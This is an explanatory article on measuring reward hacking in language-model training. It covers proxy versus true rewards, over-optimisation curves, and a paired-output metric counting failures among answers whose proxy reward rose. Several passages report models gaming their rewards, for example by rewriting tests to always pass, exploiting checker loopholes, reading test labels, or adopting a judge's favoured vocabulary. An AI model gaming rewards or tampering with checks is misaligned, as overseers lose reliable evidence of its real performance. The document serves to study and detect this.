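# Measuring task failures among outputs whose training reward rose

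## Training rewards, baselines and over-optimisation

Developers usually train a language model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it in a shorter round of training. Much of fine-tuning is now reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the *proxy reward*, a substitute for what the developers want, which is generally harder to compute. The *true task measure* is an independent check, kept out of training, of whether the answer accomplishes the task.

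*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), whose definition appears below, illustrates the difference with a household robot. Its owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares about each equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot earns 1 if it cleans only the attic and 0 if it cleans only the bedroom and kitchen. The true task measure is the number of clean rooms, so the second outcome is better even though its reward is lower.

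For language models, the proxy can be a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. It can also be another language model acting as judge, or a program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with a key. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these lose information. A reward model reduces varied human preferences to a single number, so an authoritative tone can raise the reward by itself because it tends to accompany approval. An AI judge's blind spots carry over into the rewards it gives. A checker that looks only at the final result gives the same reward to a lucky guess with invented working as to a valid derivation.

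The training loop is simple in outline. Take a prompt, sample several answers from the current model, score each one, adjust the model's weights so that the better-scoring answers become likelier and the worse-scoring ones less likely, and repeat over many prompts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, compares each answer's score with the average of its own group, so that above-average answers gain probability and below-average ones lose it. Many developers add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference copy:

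$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model being trained, $\tilde R$ the proxy reward and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The expression does not include the true task measure, so that measure rises during training only to the extent that raising $\tilde R$ also raises it.

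### Two definitions of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the common name for what goes wrong when a model raises the proxy at the expense of the task. Skalse and colleagues gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule assigning probabilities to actions, or to answers) collects under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

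$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy reward and $J_2$ is the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. The attic-only reward allows such a move. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen does not, provided that the robot always does the same thing, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that proxy while leaving fewer rooms clean.

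Even this proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth, its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average number of clean rooms is 1.8. Cleaning only the attic every day earns a proxy reward of 1 but leaves one room clean, so the proxy ranks the worse routine higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. Language models sample their answers, so they are randomised policies, and practically every proxy in use is hackable in this sense. The definition is therefore useful as a warning but poor as a measuring tool, because it shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not whether training would ever make that change. Skalse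 and colleagues call it conservative for much the same reason.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a particular starting point, which they call the base policy. They first require the proxy to be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward $R$ on the behaviour of the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=\rho>0$$

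where the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the base policy. This rules out silly cases such as a "proxy" equal to minus the true reward. The proxy is then hackable if some policy that is optimal for it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximises average speed parks its cars across the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The median true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. True reward also fell when a language model was optimised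 against a learned reward model, with a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. The score was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after optimisation without any penalty, and 16.81 with the best-tuned KL penalty.

This definition takes the base policy as its baseline, so Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. This is sensible, because a designer whose optimised policy does worse than the base policy would have done better to leave it alone. However, it means that a model that gives mediocre answers is not hacking if the base policy's answers were slightly worse, and the same model can be classified differently if the baseline changes.

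### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers had often noticed that optimising a language model hard against a reward model eventually makes its answers worse, but human judgements were too expensive for anyone to trace the effect in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those labels. This let them optimise a language model against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage.

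They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ selection, which involves no further training of the language model: sample $n$ answers, return the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. This is *over-optimisation*. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial model, and the initial model's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score:

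$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. (The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as they acknowledge.)

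On both curves, over-optimisation begins before reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance. Between the peak and the return to zero, more optimisation does harm, but the model still beats its baseline on average and so does not meet their definition.

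If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy would always raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy suggests, so random error alone does not explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to optimisation moving the model towards answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on ordinary answers, among which longer ones won, may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

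Larger proxy models and more labels reduced the decline in gold score. In this set-up, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The main limitation, they note, is that the gold model is itself only a model, so the experiment does not measure any mismatch between its labels and what people really want.

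Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve and tested it in other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and again found over-optimisation. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer with five reward models and using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, removed over-optimisation for best-of-$n$. In reinforcement learning, doing so also required a small KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of which answer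 was better in place of the gold score.

For best-of-$n$ there is now also a theorem. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert each proxy score to its percentile $u$ among the baseline's answers. Best-of-$n$ then returns an answer at percentile $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so the expected true reward is

$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

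As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ increasingly picks answers with the highest proxy scores. At $n=100$ the chosen answer comes from the top 5 per cent more than 99 times in 100, so the expected true reward depends almost entirely on those answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that this expected reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates it, because steady improvement is one of the possible outcomes. The theorem does give a reason why a rise followed by a fall is so common, and it guarantees that there is at most one peak. In one of their simulations, the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. From about $n=50$, a softer selection rule tuned against the true reward already beat plain best-of-$n$ by 10 per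 cent.

### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The baseline model has three possible outputs for a certain prompt. Each has a true probability $q$ of being acceptable and a score $s$ on an irrelevant feature that happens to affect the reward. The proxy reward is $0.6q+0.4s$.

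| Output | Baseline probability | Acceptability $q$ | Irrelevant score $s$ | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| $z_2$ | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| $z_3$ | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks good when tested on the baseline's outputs. It ranks the good output $z_1$ well above the mediocre $z_2$, and the one output it misjudges has a 1-in-50 chance of being sampled. Under the baseline, the proxy's correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, and average acceptability is 0.743.

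The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ is found by multiplying each baseline probability by $\exp(\text{proxy}/\lambda)$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the rows for the two ends of the process, and the rows between them follow from his formula.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of $z_1$ | Share of $z_2$ | Share of $z_3$ | Average proxy | Average acceptability |
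|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

This is a small example of the over-optimisation curve. Early in training, probability shifts from $z_2$ to $z_1$, as the designer hoped. Once $z_2$ has almost no probability left, the only way to raise the proxy is to shift probability from $z_1$ to $z_3$, which raises proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5. Best-of-$n$ selection shows the same pattern. Average acceptability peaks at 0.844 with four samples and drops below the baseline's 0.743 at nineteen, because that many samples have a fair chance of including a $z_3$. The proxy meets both of Laidlaw's conditions, since it correlates with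 acceptability under the baseline and the policy that maximises it does worse than the baseline.

In the row for $\lambda=0.01$, the model gives the bad output 23 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent before training, and that output has the highest proxy reward of all. Average acceptability is still 0.784, well above its starting value, so a before-and-after comparison of averages would count the training as a success, and by Laidlaw's definition no hacking has occurred.

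Both definitions and all of the curves above use averages of this kind, over prompts and sampled answers, so they do not show which outputs got worse. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, come closer to the individual case. They compare behaviour from a policy optimised on the proxy with behaviour from a reference policy, ask which a person prefers, and separate the pairs on which the proxy's ranking disagrees with that preference. They then use these pairs as training data to correct the reward function. Counting failures among the outputs whose proxy reward rose also requires pairing each output of the tuned model with a baseline output.

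## Building the metric from paired outputs

For each prompt, an evaluator gets one answer from the baseline and one from the tuned model, then checks whether the proxy reward rose and whether each answer did the task. After many prompts, the evaluator counts the failures among those on which the proxy reward rose.

The closest published metric to this one is the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues trained image-and-text models to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones, but under some reward functions the models learned to refuse harmless questions too. They compared each model with a baseline, the same model after a round of training on example answers and just before reinforcement learning, to find out how many of the bad answers came from reinforcement learning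 and how many the baseline would have given anyway. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar condition to a smaller unit, the single rubric criterion that the training verifier has newly marked as met.

### The procedure

1. Fix a set of prompts kept out of training, and use the same set for both models. Yao and colleagues' main evaluation set has 320, of which 239 are harmless and 81 risky.
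2. Generate an answer to every prompt from each model, with the same instructions, sampling settings and length limit.
3. Score both answers with the proxy reward. This should be the function that produced the training signal, applied in the same way to both answers.
4. Mark a proxy gain wherever the tuned model's score exceeds the baseline's by more than a threshold $\tau$. Yao and colleagues count any rise at all, so their $\tau$ is zero.
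5. Judge both answers on the true task measure. The judge might be an answer key, a set of hidden tests, a person or another model.
6. Count the pairs in each of eight cells: gain or no gain, baseline right or wrong, tuned model right or wrong.

The second step is easier to get wrong than it looks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study answers that go from right to wrong when a developer replaces one model version with the next. They make both models pick the most probable token at every step, so a rerun gives the same answers and verdicts. They also drop any answer that hits the length limit, because the grader would mark it wrong for being cut off. That is reasonable for their purpose, but if tuning has made a model long-winded, it hides some of the resulting failures, so it is safer to report how many answers were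 dropped for each model.

In pseudocode, with `c0` and `c1` equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure:

```
count[gain, c0, c1] = 0 for all eight cells

for x in prompts:
    y0 = baseline(x)
    y1 = tuned(x)
    gain = 1 if proxy(x, y1) - proxy(x, y0) > tau else 0
    c0 = judge(x, y0)
    c1 = judge(x, y1)
    count[gain, c0, c1] += 1

N       = number of prompts
gains   = count[1,0,0] + count[1,0,1] + count[1,1,0] + count[1,1,1]
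at_risk = count[1,1,0] + count[1,1,1]
losses  = count[1,1,0]

failure_rate_among_gains = (count[1,0,0] + losses) / gains
loss_rate_among_gains    = losses / gains
at_risk_loss_rate        = losses / at_risk
joint_rate               = losses / N
share_with_gain          = gains / N
```

A paper that prints the eight counts lets its readers work out every rate below, including any that its authors did not think of.

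### Three conditional rates and two that must go with them

Write $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the proxy rewards of the baseline and tuned answers, and $G$ for the event $r_1-r_0>\tau$, a proxy gain. The three conditional rates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{failure rate among gains} &= P(c_1=0\mid G)\\
\text{loss rate among gains} &= P(c_0=1,\;c_1=0\mid G)\\
\text{at-risk loss rate} &= P(c_1=0\mid G,\;c_0=1)
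\end{aligned}
$$

The failure rate among gains is the share of bad answers out of all those the proxy scores higher than the baseline answers. It counts a bad answer whether or not the baseline answer was also bad. It is the rate to use when the concern is what the reward reinforces. Yao and colleagues' metric has this form, but it counts answers judged to be "hacking" instead of failures.

The loss rate among gains counts only answers that got worse, so it measures how often a correct answer became wrong when the proxy rose. Its weakness is that a poor baseline guarantees a low loss rate. If the baseline solves only 10 per cent of the prompts where the proxy rose, the loss rate can be at most 10 per cent.

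The at-risk loss rate removes that dependence by leaving out prompts the baseline failed. It is the chance that the tuned model fails a task, given that the baseline succeeded at it and the proxy reward rose. It is called "at-risk" because only a correct answer can be lost.

Without the condition on the proxy, the at-risk loss rate is Sheng and Lu's negative flip rate, $P(c_1=0\mid c_0=1)$, which people already use to compare model versions. A *negative flip* is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an earlier paper on updating classifiers, uses the same name for the number of negative flips divided by all items, so anyone comparing published negative flip rates has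 to check the denominator.

Conditioning also reduces the sample size. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Sheng and Lu had between 43 and 125 problems that the old model had solved, depending on the pair of models, and 10 to 17 flips. Keeping only the proxy gains would reduce those numbers further.

Two more figures have to accompany any of the three rates. One is the share of prompts with a gain, $P(G)$. The other is the joint rate, the share of all prompts on which the proxy rose and a correct answer was lost:

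$$P(G,\;c_0=1,\;c_1=0)=P(G)\cdot P(c_0=1\mid G)\cdot P(c_1=0\mid G,\;c_0=1).$$

The joint rate reflects what a user of the model would notice. The conditional rate can be alarmingly high even when almost nothing has gone wrong, if the proxy rose on only a handful of prompts.

### A worked example

The counts below are invented. A developer has tuned a model and run both versions on 1,000 prompts.

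| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 320 | 100 | 110 | 170 | 700 |
| No proxy gain | 175 | 5 | 15 | 105 | 300 |
| All prompts | 495 | 105 | 125 | 275 | 1,000 |

The rates follow by division. The last column gives the same rates with no condition on the proxy.

| | Among gains | Among the rest | All prompts |
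|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 270/700 = 38.6% | 110/300 = 36.7% | 380/1,000 = 38.0% |
| Loss rate | 100/700 = 14.3% | 5/300 = 1.7% | 105/1,000 = 10.5% |
| At-risk loss rate | 100/420 = 23.8% | 5/180 = 2.8% | 105/600 = 17.5% |

The share of prompts with a gain is 70 per cent and the joint rate is 10 per cent.

The failure rate is similar on prompts where the proxy rose (38.6 per cent) and on the others (36.7 per cent), but the at-risk loss rate differs sharply. The tuned model lost nearly a quarter of the baseline's correct answers on prompts where the proxy rose, and about one in 36 on the others.

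The failure rate hides this because most of the failures it counts are old ones. Of the 270 failures among the gains, 170 are on prompts that the baseline had not solved either. Repairs then cover up much of what is left. The baseline failed 40 per cent of the prompts in each group. Among the gains, losses added 14.3 points to that and repairs took away 15.7, which leaves 38.6. In the other group losses added 1.7 and repairs took away 5, which leaves 36.7. So tuning changed a great many answers in the first group and few in the second, and the failure rate ends up almost the same in both. (Two samples from a single unchanged model would show some losses as well, so 23.8 per cent is not yet an estimate of what training did.)

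Suppose a second model has a proxy gain on only 20 of the 1,000 prompts. The baseline solved 12 of those 20, and the second model fails 3 of the 12. Its loss rate among gains is 15 per cent and its at-risk loss rate is 25 per cent, both slightly worse than the first model's. But only 3 of its proxy gains came with a broken answer, compared with 100 of the first model's. The joint rates show this difference, at 0.3 per cent for the second model and 10 per cent for the first.

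### Comparing the failure rate among gains with the overall failure rate

Yao and colleagues put their rate next to the share of hacking outputs over all prompts. When the rate among gains is the higher of the two, they conclude that reinforcement learning is creating new failures and has not merely inherited old ones. I​f $F_G$ is the failure rate among gains, $F_{\text{rest}}$ the failure rate on the remaining prompts and $F$ the overall rate, then

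$$F_G-F=\big(1-P(G)\big)\,\big(F_G-F_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

In the worked example the gap is $0.3\times1.9$, or about 0.6 of a percentage point, for a model that now gets 100 previously correct answers wrong. The gap also shrinks as the proxy rises on more prompts. Successful training raises the proxy on nearly every prompt, and at a gain share of 95 per cent the gap is only a twentieth of the difference between the two groups.

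A positive gap can also appear when training has created no failures. Suppose the tuned model fails on exactly the same prompts as the baseline, which are 300 of the 700 prompts with a gain and 60 of the other 300. The failure rate is then 42.9 per cent among gains and 36 per cent overall, although no answer has got worse. The gap appears because the proxy rose more often on prompts that the model was already failing. That is a fault in the reward and worth finding, but distinguishing it from new damage requires a rate that uses $c_0$.

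Yao and colleagues have separate evidence of damage. A second judge sees the baseline and tuned answers to each prompt and scores both from 0 to 10. Their "Worse Rate" is the share of prompts on which the tuned answer scores lower, whether or not the proxy rose. Restricting it to prompts where the proxy rose would give something close to the loss rate among gains, using data they had already collected.

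### What the metric leaves out

The proxy and the task result can each rise or fall. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post about a small language model trained to play Wordle, names three of the four combinations. It calls a policy faithful if both rise, hacking if the proxy rises and the task result falls, and bad if both fall. It leaves the fourth, in which the proxy falls and the task result rises, unnamed, but describes it as less common and gives the example of a badly specified reward that penalises good behaviour.

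Those labels apply to the average results of a whole policy over 200 secret words. The same four combinations apply to single pairs of answers, except that a right-or-wrong judge leaves most pairs unchanged. For the 1,000 prompts:

| | Task better | Task worse | Task unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy up | 110 | 100 | 490 |
| Proxy not up | 15 | 5 | 280 |

The metric excludes the bottom row. The 5 losses in that row are ordinary negative flips, which could come from the model forgetting something during tuning. In the row's 15 improvements, the output got better but the proxy did not rise. Neither group shows whether a rising proxy can be trusted, but both matter when deciding whether to release the model.

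The two loss rates also don't depend on the 110 improvements in the top row. They measure one kind of harm, so a model with a high at-risk loss rate can still be better than its baseline overall, as this one is by 20 prompts.

Some of the unchanged pairs matter too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats a rising proxy with falling task performance as a signal of over-optimisation but not as a full definition of reward hacking, because an exploit can also raise the proxy and leave the quality of the work unchanged. In one example, the developers of a production system were revising a prompt, not a model's weights. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the judge's pass rate for the system's rationales rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. In such a case, a loss rate could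 be close to zero. The failure rate among gains would at least include the wrong answers that now scored higher, which is a good reason to report it despite its faults.

With a pass-or-fail proxy, a gain means that the baseline's answer failed and the tuned model's passed. A correct baseline answer can then be at risk only if the proxy wrongly failed it. If the proxy never fails correct work, the loss rate among gains is always zero and the at-risk loss rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), however bad the tuned model's answers are.

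Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment where this would matter. The model has to combine given numbers into a sum that hits a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file holds the test. It can pass by finding a correct sum or by rewriting the test to always pass. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models switched from correct solutions to cheating during training. On a prompt where that happened, the baseline passed honestly and the tuned model passed by cheating, so the proxy was 1 both times. The pair is a loss but not a gain, so it falls in the bottom row of the table above. For proxies of this kind, it makes more sense to count losses among all pairs in which the tuned answer passes.

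### Other measures called a hacking rate

Many papers report a "reward hacking rate", but few of those figures can substitute for any of the rates above. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained small models to answer medical exam questions, with the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. Their hacking rate is the rate of format violations, meaning phrases that give away the answer inside the reasoning block or too much text before it, regardless of whether the answer is correct. One of their models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had a hacking rate of 0.60 before they tuned it, when it could not yet have learned to exploit their reward. The rate is useful for checking whether a model follows instructions, and they also report accuracy, but the rate involves no comparison of paired answers.

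Other measures compare the proxy with the truth at a single moment, with no baseline. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as hacking if it passes the test file but the sum is wrong. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots with a video model as the only source of reward, sorts failures by whether the video model was fooled. It classes a failure with high perceived progress as reward hacking and attributes one with low perceived progress to a reward too weak to learn from. The paired metric does not make this useful distinction, but without a baseline, failures would be labeled as reward hacking even if the policy had fooled the video model just as often before training.

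*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a "hacked share", the proportion of a verifier's accepted answers that are wrong, and distinguishes growth in this share from reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. The share can grow without reward hacking in their sense. Suppose a verifier at first accepts 50 right answers and 5 wrong ones out of 100, and after more training accepts 60 right and 15 wrong. The hacked share rises from 9 to 20 per cent, but the number of right answers also rises. For a pass-or-fail proxy, the failure rate among gains is the hacked share among newly accepted answers only.

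For agents, which take many actions before they finish, researchers also have to decide whether to look for hacking in the agent's actions or in the work it submits. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) looks at actions, and counts tampering with a test as hacking even if the agent also solves the problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, has judges look at the final submission. On one of its tasks, agents often read the test labels, but judges are told not to count this as hacking in itself if the submitted solution doesn't use them. Its headline figure of 57.1 per cent is a share of judges' decisions pooled over tasks whose own rates run from 16.3 to 82.5 per cent, so it depends on the mix of tasks.

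The measured rate also depends on the unit counted. The hack rate in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) is the share of trajectories in which the agent triggers at least one planted hack, and a trajectory can contain several games. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of hacking in each game, independent of the others, its hack rate would be 5 per cent over one game and 40 per cent over ten. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts rubric criteria instead of answers. Its "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and a stronger judge rejects, again with no baseline.

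*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate and recommends reporting absolute rates alongside any multiplier. One benchmark it discusses found exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for a sibling model tuned by reinforcement learning. The second rate is about 23 times the first, but that ratio alone doesn't show that the tuned model did not exploit the benchmark in about six cases out of seven. In the worked example above, the at-risk loss rate is more than eight times as high among the gains as among the other prompts, but the lower rate is based on five answers.

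## Deciding what counts as a rise in the proxy

Changing the baseline, or how large a rise must be to count, changes which pairs are proxy gains, so the same tuned model can have a very different failure rate.

### Choosing the baseline

The usual baseline is the model just before the training under study. When developers train a model first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, a baseline taken between the two stages, like that of Yao and colleagues, isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A baseline from before both stages would mix the two effects, which matters if the example answers had already taught the model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues check for that by testing their models before, between and after the two stages.

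Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the checkpoint before reinforcement learning is typically also the reference model in the KL penalty. Using it as the baseline also fits Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking. However, comparing against this checkpoint combines all the effects of training, including forgetting and changes of style, and doesn't show when they happened.

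To follow changes over time, Mahmoud and colleagues compare each checkpoint with the one 25 training iterations earlier. Let $S^{(t)}=1$ if the training verifier marks a rubric criterion as met at checkpoint $t$, and let $J^{(t)}=1$ if all three models on a reference panel reject that verdict. The criterion is newly credited when $N^{(t)}=S^{(t)}(1-S^{(t-1)})$ equals 1. With $w$ for the criterion's weight in the rubric, their exploitation rate is

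$$\frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}.$$

Conditioning on new credits only partly removes confounds from the base model's behaviour, although Mahmoud and colleagues argue that it removes them. It excludes any credit that the model has held continuously since the start. But a credit that the original model had, lost at one checkpoint and regained at the next counts as new, and with sampled answers some credits will come and go by chance.

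A third possible baseline is a model trained on the same task without the loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built maths environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. They also trained models on the same problems with the loophole removed, and call a model a "hacking model" only if it earns more reward than the corresponding model trained without the loophole. Both models go through similar training, so better formatting and ordinary forgetting affect both and largely cancel out. Most of the remaining difference in reward is due to the loophole.

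Wang and colleagues measure each model's reward under its own reward function. To compute the paired metric, an evaluator would have to score both answers with the flawed function, because comparing scores from two different functions would not show whether the reward rose under either one.

Developers can't train a clean model by removing a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues accept that a clean model is usually unavailable, so their detection method takes its threshold from the initial model, which they assume does not hack. A single clean model is also an unreliable baseline because separate training runs differ by chance. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), three runs on a "Clean" set of tasks improved on the base model by 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 percentage points, and three on an "Orig" set improved by 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. Every Clean run beat every Orig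 run, but two Clean runs differed by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.6-point difference between the two groups' averages.

Finally, an evaluator can average over several baseline answers, since a single one may be unusually good or bad. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) do something similar in *Poolwise*, where they take each answer's score and subtract the mean score of up to twelve reference answers to the same prompt. The result depends on which models wrote the references. When they used six references from a Qwen model instead of twelve from two models, the answers they selected were 0.03 to 0.09 points worse on a 0-to-4 helpfulness scale. For the paired metric, the extra answers should therefore come from the baseline itself, at the same sampling settings.

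An average reward also doesn't correspond to any single baseline answer, so there is no verdict $c_0$ and the loss rates are undefined. It is better to pair the tuned answer with each baseline answer and average the results over the pairs.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose that the first 25 iterations of training bring 100 new credits, of which 40 are wrong, and the next 25 bring 50 more, of which 30 are wrong. With the previous checkpoint as baseline, the failure rate is 40 per cent and then 60 per cent. With the untuned model as baseline, the rate at the second checkpoint is

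$$\frac{40+30}{100+50}=46.7\%,$$

provided that the model has lost none of its earlier credits and none of the earlier verdicts has changed. If it has meanwhile lost 20 of the 60 correct credits from the first window, the fixed-baseline rate is 70/130, or 53.8 per cent. If it has instead lost 20 of the wrong ones, the rate is 50/130, or 38.5 per cent. The moving-baseline rate is 60 per cent in all three cases.

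The 60 per cent figure is the better guide to whether to continue training, because it describes what training is adding now. The fixed-baseline rate is more relevant to deciding whether to release the model, since users get the accumulated result. Wahi uses both kinds of comparison. A change from one step to the next signals over-optimisation, while subtracting the base policy's gap between proxy and true reward separates the proxy's original errors from those that optimisation amplified.

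A moving baseline can miss slow changes. If an answer's reward rises by 0.1 in every window and the threshold is 0.2, the answer never counts as a gain, even though its reward is 1 point higher after ten windows. A correct answer that becomes wrong also counts as a loss only in the window where it changes, because the baseline answer is wrong from then on.

The mix of new credits also changes. A model tends to earn credit on easy criteria first, so later credits come from harder ones, where the verifier may be less reliable. The moving rate could therefore rise without any change in how the model earns credit. This probably doesn't fully explain the rise that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because it occurred with their weak verifier but not with their strong one.

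### Why the condition is a difference

When a reward model is trained on people's preferences, the level of its scores is arbitrary from one prompt to the next. The simpler method of counting the failures among all outputs with a high proxy reward therefore does not work well for such a model.

The standard way to fit such a model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_a$ to answer $y_b$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

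$$P(y_a\succ y_b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Now add to every reward a constant that depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_a)-r'(x,y_b)=r(x,y_a)+c(x)-r(x,y_b)-c(x)=r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b).$$

The two reward functions predict the same preferences, so no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can distinguish them. The constant cancels from a proxy gain for the same reason, with $y_1$ and $y_0$ in place of $y_a$ and $y_b$, but it remains in a raw score.

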